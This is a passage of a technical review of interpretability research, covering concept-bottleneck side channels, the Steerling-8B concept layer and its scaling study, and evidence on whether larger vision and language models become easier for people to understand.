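The usual fix is to add a side channel for unlabelled information. This can bring accuracy back to that of an ordinary network, whatever concepts are on the list. But the model may then bypass the concepts, as in the earlier case where one unlabelled neuron encodes the answer.

Debot and Marra point out that a model may use its side channel either because concepts are missing or because its second stage is too simple. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A weighted sum of the two concepts cannot express this rule because it cannot represent an interaction between them. A side channel can provide one neuron for "first but not second" and another for "second but not first", which the weighted sum can add. The model then uses unlabelled neurons even though the two concepts contain all the information the task needs.

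If the second stage is complicated, such as a neural network that combines the concepts, the model may need no side channel, but people can no longer read how it reaches its answer.

### Penalising the side channel

The Sidechannel Independence Score compares a model's predictions with and without the side channel's real content, and Debot and Marra also turned this comparison into a penalty. Training minimises

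$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{concept}} + \beta\, D\big(p(y \mid c, z),\; p(y \mid c, \bar z)\big)$$

where $c$ stands for the concepts, $z$ for the side channel's real content and $\bar z$ for a learned replacement that is the same for every input. $D$ measures how much the predicted probabilities change when $\bar z$ replaces $z$, and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. The researchers also rounded every concept estimate to 0 or 1 before the second stage, because a network can otherwise hide extra information in the exact value of a concept, a problem called leakage.

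They tested the penalty on two tasks with values of $\beta$ up to 5. The first used CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled with attributes such as "blond hair" and "beard". The models had to predict three further labels, "male", "young" and "attractive", which the other attributes don't fully determine. The second task was to add two handwritten digits. Its concepts were the identities of the digits, which are enough to determine the sum.

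Without the penalty, models relied heavily on the side channel even for adding digits, which a neural network in the second stage could have done from the concepts alone. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't discourage a model from using unlabelled neurons to reach the right answer. With the penalty, the models with a neural second stage added digits accurately from the concepts alone, so they became interpretable by this score with almost no loss of accuracy.

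On the digit task, models with a linear second stage were either accurate but entirely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. One model that applies learned logical rules initially had the same difficulty. With rules taken from a decision tree, it became nearly perfect on both accuracy and independence. The steep trade-off had come from how the model learned its rules, and neither the concepts nor the use of readable rules made it unavoidable.

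On CelebA, strengthening the penalty gradually reduced both accuracy and the model's dependence on the side channel. The most accurate linear model trained with the penalty reached 84.75 per cent, compared with 84.94 per cent without it. Most of the weight in its second stage had moved from unlabelled neurons to concepts such as "grey hair". The loss of 0.19 percentage points is small, but penalised models that depended even less on the side channel lost more. The trade-off curves include only the best settings found in a search, which makes the trade-off look smoother than a single training run would.

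A score of 50 per cent can mean that the concepts contribute nothing, because on a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, a model that always predicts "yes" without its side channel will match an accurate model half the time. Debot and Marra give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 58 to 62 per cent for a score of 60 per cent on 1,000 test cases, but the inequality they use gives about 56 to 64 per cent.

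### The concept layer of Steerling-8B

A language model has to write about far more subjects than a list of facial attributes can cover. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used more than 33,000 concepts to train Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. They work at Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that models can be made interpretable with little loss of accuracy.

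No suitable list of concepts existed, so the researchers built one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the researchers grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 concepts. They trained a smaller network to label the whole training set of more than a trillion tokens. To check that the concept names meant something to people, they showed annotators lists of words typical of a concept and asked how well different names fitted. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This blind comparison covered only 34 concepts and tested the names rather than the finished model.

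Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in tokens hidden at random in a text, whereas an autoregressive model predicts each token from the ones before it. Madsen and colleagues chose diffusion partly because the model learns to handle missing tokens, so hiding a word in a prompt is a natural way to test how much it matters.

The concept layer sits just before the output. It splits the transformer's final activations $h$ into three parts:

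$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is the sum of the labelled concepts' directions, each multiplied by how active that concept is. The second, $\hat u$, is the same sum for 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model develops during training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains. Because the output layer is linear, the score for each possible token is the sum of three contributions, one from each part. A score of 9 for the token "goal" might be made up of 3 from labelled concepts such as "football", 5 from unlabelled concepts and 1 from the residual.

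Three losses join the usual one:

- **Concept loss** trains the model to detect the labelled concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its estimates for individual tokens. If it gives "football" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, the probability that the concept appears at least once is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$.
- **Reconstruction loss** trains the unlabelled concepts to represent what the labelled ones miss, which shrinks the residual.
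- **Independence loss** penalises correlation between the labelled and unlabelled parts, so that the second does not repeat the first.

Training also drops the residual at random to reduce the model's reliance on it. Part of the time, training replaces the model's concept estimates with the correct labels.

### How much passes through the labels

This layer constrains the model much less than a true bottleneck does. The residual is defined as $h - \hat k - \hat u$, so the three parts always add up to $h$. When the finished model runs with nothing dropped or replaced, its output layer receives the same activations it would have received without the concept layer. The layer therefore constrains the model only through training, and during the main training run the reconstruction and independence losses adjusted only the unlabelled concepts. This makes a small loss of performance less surprising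 than it would be if every prediction had to pass through 33,000 named concepts.

Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual, so that everything had to pass through the labelled and unlabelled concepts, but kept it because removing it reduced the model's ability too much. Even without the residual, the model would have had three times as many unlabelled concepts as labelled ones.

They measure the use of the layer with a score called concept contribution:

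$$\frac{|k| + |u|}{|k| + |u| + |e|}$$

Here $k$, $u$ and $e$ are the contributions of the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the residual to a token's score. Steerling-8B averages 0.876 on this measure, so about 12 per cent comes from the residual. But the measure counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together. Contributions of 8, 1 and 1 give 0.9, and so do 1, 8 and 1, although people could read most of the first prediction and very little of the second. We therefore cannot conclude from the 0.876 that labelled concepts account for most of a prediction.

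Contributions can also cancel. If the labelled part adds 6, the unlabelled part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the measure is 0.92, even though the residual supplied half of the token's final score of 2. A version of Debot and Marra's test would be more informative. It would replace the unlabelled part and the residual with their averages and count how many predicted tokens stay the same, which would directly measure how far the named concepts determine the output.

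### The scaling study

To measure the cost of the layer, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models, autoregressive and diffusion, each with and without concepts. Every family had four compute budgets, and for each budget the researchers trained several model sizes and estimated the lowest loss that any size could reach. They then fitted a power law:

$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha_L}$$

where $C$ is training compute and $L^*$ is that lowest loss. A more negative exponent $\alpha_L$ means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. A separate fit estimated the irreducible loss, the level that remains with unlimited data and weights. The ranges in the table are 90 per cent confidence intervals.

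| Family | Loss exponent | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability adds "a small, fixed per-backbone offset" and no growing penalty. The offset is a difference in the exponents for both the loss and the best model size. For autoregressive models, the exponent for model size rises from 0.528 to 0.621, so with ten times as much compute, the best model is 4.2 times as large instead of 3.4 times.

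A fixed difference between loss exponents does not mean a fixed cost. If the loss of the ordinary models falls as $C^{-0.060}$ and that of the concept models as $C^{-0.070}$, the compute multiplier changes in proportion to

$$C^{\,1 - 0.070/0.060} = C^{-0.17}$$

The fits then imply that each tenfold increase in compute divides the multiplier by about 1.5, or by 2.3 for the diffusion models, so interpretability requires proportionally less extra compute at larger scales. Had the exponents differed in the other direction, the multiplier would have grown without limit. Taken literally, the fits imply that a multiplier of 2 at one budget would fall to 1.4 at ten times that budget and 0.9 at a hundred times, where the interpretable model would take less compute to train than the ordinary one.

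That is probably too optimistic. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slope to the fixed size of the concept list. Their smallest transformer has 9 million weights without concepts and 83 million with them, so the concept layer accounts for most of the weights in a small model. At 3 billion weights it adds only 8 per cent. The concept models improve faster because this overhead shrinks relative to their size, and there is no reason to expect the faster improvement to continue once the overhead is negligible. The fitted irreducible losses are another reason for caution, because they are about 0.7 lower for the concept models even though they should depend mainly on how predictable the text is.

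Steerling-8B's loss confirms that the steep slope does not last. It was 2.72, while the simple power law predicted 2.25. A fit that includes an irreducible loss came much closer, at 2.61. At the ordinary diffusion models' slope, the remaining gap of 0.11 is equivalent to about 2.2 times as much compute. The researchers trained no 8-billion-weight model without concepts for comparison, so some of that gap may come from differences in data and training schedule.

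The compute budgets that Madsen and colleagues list also span less than the three orders of magnitude they describe. The budgets run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations for the ordinary models and from $10^{19}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ for the concept models, so the two kinds overlap only over a tenfold range. Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about 760 times the largest budget of any ordinary model in the study.

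Within that range, the results are good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow quickly, but they don't establish its size. Exponents describe each curve's slope but not its height, so they can't be converted into a compute multiplier like the 8 to 14 that Mack and colleagues estimate for the ParityTransformer.

The layer's own computation is easier to predict. If the list of concepts is fixed, the layer's weights grow in proportion to the transformer's width, while the transformer's weights grow with the square of its width and with its depth. The layer makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B and would fall below 1 per cent in the largest models. Labelling the data adds perhaps 2 per cent to the training compute, assuming two operations per weight of the labelling network for each token. But the layer's share of the model falls with scale only if the list grows more slowly than the model,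 and Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. By their formula, a million labelled concepts would add about 8 billion weights to a model of Steerling-8B's width, doubling its size.

### Whether the concepts improve with scale

Madsen and colleagues also found that four measures of the concept layer improved as compute increased in both families. The table shows their values at three stages of Steerling-8B's training. Mid-training was a shorter run on data with more mathematics and code, and instruction tuning then trained the model to follow requests.

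| Measure | First training run | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Progress was less steady within this model than across the small ones. The independence loss rose sharply in the last third of the first run, and instruction tuning nearly doubled it. Madsen and colleagues suggest that the first rise happened because the model was processing heavily masked text and relying more on its own concept estimates.

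The concept loss is hard to judge without a baseline. If ten of the 33,732 concepts applied to each passage, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of 0.0027. A loss of 0.002 may therefore be only a modest improvement on guessing.

Concept alignment comes closest to measuring whether the labels are right. A language model reads a concept's name and the tokens its direction favours most, then rates how well they match. The same model wrote the original tags, so its ratings may share their mistakes. The scores also exist only for models with a concept layer, so they cannot show that the transformer beneath it is easier to understand than an ordinary one, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that it is.

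A more practical test is whether the concepts control the text. The researchers added a concept's direction to the model's activations while it wrote, and a language model rated the result from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. After the first training run, this raised the concept score from 0.03 to 1.07, but about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions. Mid-training, which included short phases of training with such edits, raised the concept score to 1.25 and the quality score from 0.97 to 1.06. In a separate, shorter experiment that isolated these phases, the concept score rose from 1.21 to 1.24 and the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14, while scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. On the earlier version of the model, describing the concept in the prompt instead had scored 0.91 for concept and 1.59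 for quality. The labelled directions therefore affect what the model writes, but the text is less fluent than when the prompt describes the concept.

### Comparison with other language models

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent. Each column covers a different set of tests, so scores can't be compared across columns.

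| Model | Type | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | Diffusion | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Autoregressive | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Autoregressive | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | Autoregressive | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | Autoregressive | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Autoregressive | 67.3 | 51.7 |

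Before instruction tuning, the six other models average 57.8 per cent, and Steerling-8B is 6.2 points, or 11 per cent, behind. After instruction tuning, it is 11.8 points, or 26 per cent, behind the average of the other five. The claim of 10 per cent therefore holds only before instruction tuning.

Even there, Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek depends on one test, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. Steerling-8B scores 44.4 per cent on it, compared with 13.1 for LLaMA 2 and 17.4 for DeepSeek, but it scored 14.0 before mid-training added more mathematics. Without GSM8K, it would fall slightly behind both models. Madsen and colleagues also describe it as ahead of models with comparable budgets, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that every other model used at least twice as much compute.

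Steerling-8B's diffusion training makes the comparison harder to interpret. Five of the six other models are autoregressive, so a difference in scores could come from diffusion, the concept layer, the data or the amount of compute. The other diffusion model, LLaDA, scores 10 points higher before instruction tuning, which suggests that diffusion alone does not explain the deficit, but LLaDA also had more compute and different data. During Steerling-8B's first training run, the share of tokens hidden in each text gradually rose to about 80 per cent, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Mid-training repaired this, but a better schedule for hiding tokens might have produced a stronger model.

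The concept layer could reduce performance by more or less than these scores suggest. Only a comparison with the same diffusion model, trained on the same data without concepts, could separate its effect from the others.

Barbiero and his coauthors built language models from their own theory of interpretability and report that these performed as well as equivalent opaque models, a comparison missing from the benchmarks for Steerling-8B. Their result agrees with the claim that interpretability can come with little loss of performance. The two groups are not fully independent, as Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for his comments on their paper.

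Steerling-8B also does not meet the standard set by Barbiero's theory. One premise of the theory is that fixing the concepts a user understands should fix the model's output, but in Steerling-8B a change in the unlabelled concepts or the residual can change the next token while every labelled concept stays the same. Another premise is that people must be able to follow how the concepts combine. After mid-training, Steerling-8B uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts for each token, so a person checking a single token could face 160 contributions, most of them without a label from the original list.

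## Whether more capable models become easier to understand without intervention

How much a constraint helps depends on how easy the network would have been to understand without it. If ordinary networks become easier to understand as they become more capable, designers could get some interpretability without intervening, and a constraint might add less. Otherwise, interpretability has to come from how a network is designed or trained.

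### Olah's curve

Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, described a curve that Chris Olah, then head of an interpretability team at OpenAI, liked to draw. It plots how interpretable models are against how strong they are:

1. Very simple models are clear. People can read a linear regression from its coefficients.
2. Somewhat stronger models are confusing, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts their task needs and use muddled substitutes.
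3. Still stronger models become clearer again as they learn the real concepts, up to about human-level performance.
4. Beyond that, the concepts stay crisp but become alien to people.

Hubinger thought the final decline might disappear if AI systems helped people with the interpreting. Olah commented that Hubinger's post described his views fairly accurately. When asked about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program stronger than any human player, Olah guessed that it used abstractions that players lack but could learn with effort. On this view, "alien" concepts become increasingly hard to understand but are not necessarily beyond people.

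Olah later warned against taking the curve too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017, and called it a vague idea that might not be true. He based it on his informal experience with image classifiers. A linear classifier of handwritten digits is easy to understand, and a network with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks for digits or CIFAR images are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, has quite a few interpretable neurons, and InceptionV1, from 2014, seems clearer still.

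The models in this list were trained on different data, from digits to the far more varied photographs of ImageNet, so the list cannot separate the effect of a stronger model from that of harder data. Olah offered several explanations for why weak models are confusing, which have different consequences for constraints. If the cause is that they cannot express the right concepts, a constraint that reduces capacity could make them more confusing. If the cause is overfitting, a penalty that prevents it could improve both clarity and accuracy, as Di Cecco's penalty did on the wine data. If the cause is superposition, extra neurons might help by giving features more room.

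These causes could also interact. A feature that detects one memorised image is almost never active, which favours superposition. Olah added that the pattern might be specific to vision. He suspected that in language models superposition matters most, because their features are usually much sparser.

However, the methods a weak model uses in place of better ones can still be easy to understand. Gao and colleagues studied a bracket-counting circuit that used a poor method, but they could explain it and predict its errors.

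Daniel Filan raised a different objection in a review under Hubinger's post, arguing that a network may use concepts that are easy to understand but hard to recover from its weights. People's concepts are easy for other people to understand, yet neuroscientists struggle to find them in the brain's wiring. He considered the evidence from image classifiers weak, because nobody knew in detail how those networks built the concepts they appeared to use.

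### Testing nine image classifiers on people

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used a large experiment, rather than informal impressions, to test whether more capable models are easier to understand. They chose nine image models with 6.8 to 89 million weights and randomly selected 84 units (single neurons or channels) from each.

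In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Someone who noticed that the first nine images all contained wheels, for example, would choose the photograph with a wheel. Guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were either real photographs or synthetic pictures generated to activate the unit. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 76,000 of their 130,000 responses passed the quality checks.

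With real photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million did not help either. With synthetic pictures as references, scores tended to fall as accuracy rose. The two newest designs did worse than the oldest, GoogLeNet.

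GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the last and clearest model on Olah's list. The experiment started with that model, so it did not test the rise in clarity from small digit classifiers to InceptionV1. It is evidence against the prediction that clarity keeps increasing beyond InceptionV1. But the largest model tested was only about 13 times the size of the smallest, and the largest vision model at the time had 22 billion weights, roughly 250 times as many as the largest one tested.

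A score of 80 per cent also overstates how well people understood the units, because each trial used the two photographs that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Scores fell sharply, and with synthetic pictures they were close to chance. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 per cent of images do, so people had understood only the very top of the unit's range.

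The experiment included one constrained network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Synthetic pictures made from it helped people significantly more than those made from an ordinary ResNet-50. This result supports the visual evidence of Engstrom and colleagues with a test on independent viewers. But even for this network, real photographs helped much more than synthetic pictures, and Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that no training scheme they tested made units more interpretable overall.

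### Newer vision models and a flaw in the test

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people could partly solve the 2023 task by elimination. The researchers replaced the nine strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They had used the weakly activating images to work out what the unit did not respond to.

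In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. However, the models are nearly tied when their gains are measured as a share of the points available above baseline. ResNet-50 gained 58 per cent of its 40 available points, and ViT-B/32 gained 57 per cent of its 46.4. The small differences between models in the 2023 results are therefore unreliable, but the correction doesn't reveal any benefit of scale. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later introduced an automated score that correlates well with the human results, and that score may have the same flaw.

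Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people can't solve by elimination. In one, participants saw images that activated a feature, with maps of where it was active, then clicked where they expected it to appear in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders rather than single neurons. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

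All six models were vision transformers. Two learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images, with or without captions, and serve as a starting point for many tasks. In the table, a location score of 50 is chance level. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, and confidence is their own rating from 1 to 5.

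| Model | Training | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The foundation models were more accurate on ImageNet than ViT-B, the model of the same size trained on labelled images, but every one of them was less interpretable. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for both location and agreement. The impression that a model is clear is therefore poor evidence that it is interpretable, and Olah's observations relied on such impressions.

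Part of the gap may arise because the researchers chose the features that mattered most for recognising ImageNet classes, which probably favours models trained on class labels. In the only comparison of model sizes, ViT-B did better than ViT-S on both location and agreement, which also fits Olah's view. But this is a single pair, and the larger model's autoencoder had twice as many features.

Colin and colleagues call interpretability and capability "largely orthogonal" because none of the correlations between the two was significant. But with only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to reach significance by their method. All six correlations for classification and segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions) were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. The data are too few to rule out a substantial trade-off, and they don't support the idea that more capable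 models are easier to understand.

The best predictor of interpretability was locality, meaning how tightly a feature's activity is concentrated in one part of an image. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and its location score was 8.6 points higher than DINOv2's. But people's descriptions of its features fitted the images hardly any better (0.260 against 0.259, where chance is 0.19). Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link of this kind among individual units.

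Convolutional networks may fit Olah's curve better. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used automated measures of clarity and compared them with human judgements in user studies. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower than larger ones, which is consistent with the rising part of the curve. But vision transformers also tended to score low, so the type of network matters as well as its capability.

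### Neurons in larger language models

Early evidence from language models was discouraging. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) tested the interpretability of neurons automatically, using GPT-4 to write the descriptions. Bau Lab's summary of this work, *Automated Interpretability*, reports that scores fell sharply as the model under study grew. The neurons might have been muddled, or too subtle for GPT-4 to describe. In the blind test by Elhage and colleagues, people could explain about the same share of neurons in the largest ordinary model as in smaller ones.

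An average across neurons can hide opposite changes in different neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. They paired neurons from different models if each was the other's closest match. The language models had up to 30 billion weights, and the vision models had up to 5 billion.

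The number of Rosetta Neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share of the total falls to about a fifth of what it was. As models grew, Rosetta Neurons became more selective, while the others stayed unselective or became less selective. In the vision models, an AI judge checked whether the images that most activated each neuron shared a single theme. The share of neurons that passed rose with model size among Rosetta Neurons and fell among the rest.

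Dravid and colleagues explain this as a network dividing limited room among features of unequal importance. They rank the features, with feature $r$ having an importance $w_r$ proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, and let $s_r$ measure how strongly that feature stands out from interference in its best neuron. The network then solves

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \; \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

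where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a muddled feature is worth more than polishing a clear one. The solution is $s_r = (r_0/r)^\beta - 1$ for features ranked above a cutoff $r_0$, and zero for the rest.

Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and the cutoff is 10. The fifth feature has a score of 3, and every feature from the tenth onwards stays in superposition. Raising the cutoff to 100 requires about 120 times as many neurons. The fifth feature's score rises to 399, and the fiftieth has a score of 3. The larger network has ten times as many clear features, but they occupy a smaller share of its neurons.

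This could reconcile Olah's impressions with the human experiments. Someone looking for striking neurons would find more and clearer ones in a larger network, while a random sample like that of Zimmermann and colleagues would show little change. A single Rosetta Neuron scored 0.98 out of 1 at picking out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages, while another JavaScript-responsive neuron, without a match in the other model, scored 0.09.

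However, the clarity measures are automated proxies, and some of the increase may come from how neurons are selected. In a larger model, the closest match is chosen from more neurons, which might leave only the most distinctive ones.

### Circuits and explanations at different sizes

Circuits don't follow a simple trend with size either. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counted how many attention heads had to be removed, most important first, to cut a model's performance on a task by 80 per cent. The tasks were choosing the correct name from two, continuing a repeated sequence and recalling a fact.

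| Model | Names | Repeated sequence | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 5 | cannot do the task | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is much larger than any effect of size. Venkatesh attributes it to Qwen2.5's design, in which several heads share part of their computation. The counts are hard to compare because removing one shared part in Qwen2.5 disables six or seven heads at once. The two families also had different training data.

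A circuit that is easy to break can still be hard to understand. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both names and facts was in the first layer, so it may do some general processing that every task needs. If so, finding it would explain little about how the model recalls a fact.

Explanations of single predictions don't clearly improve with model size. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (2024) compared four sizes of one language model, using a method that estimates which words mattered to a prediction. Larger models were more accurate, and the estimates seemed to reflect their behaviour better. But the words the method highlighted did not overlap more with those people had marked as important.

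### How the price of a constraint would change

If Olah's curve is right, both weak models and some stronger ones are readable. A network on the rising part of the curve would get clearer as it improved, and one near the top would already use mostly human concepts. A constraint that favours such concepts would change that network less and might lower its performance less, but it would also improve its readability less.

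The curve also suggests that a constraint that weakens a network on the rising part could make its concepts more confused, undoing some of the constraint's benefit. Comparisons at equal loss can't reveal this because they hold ability fixed. With a fixed compute budget, the alternative to a sparse transformer is a much stronger dense one, which, if the curve is right, would be easier to understand than the dense baseline that Gao and colleagues used.

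If scale alone doesn't make models easier to understand, designers have to train for interpretability at every size, but scale may still make that training more worthwhile. Larger sparse transformers can have smaller circuits and a lower loss, and Madsen and colleagues found that their measures of concept quality improved with compute. In both cases, the training already favoured interpretability. Even in sparse transformers, though, more capable models didn't reliably have simpler circuits, since longer training usually made the circuits larger.

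The evidence favours training models to be interpretable over waiting for more capable models to become so on their own, at least for typical neurons in vision models. It doesn't establish how the resulting loss of accuracy changes with scale, because most of these studies compared finished models that differed in data, design and training objective as well as size. A direct test would train one design at several sizes on the same data, with and without an interpretability constraint, and have people interpret both versions at each size.
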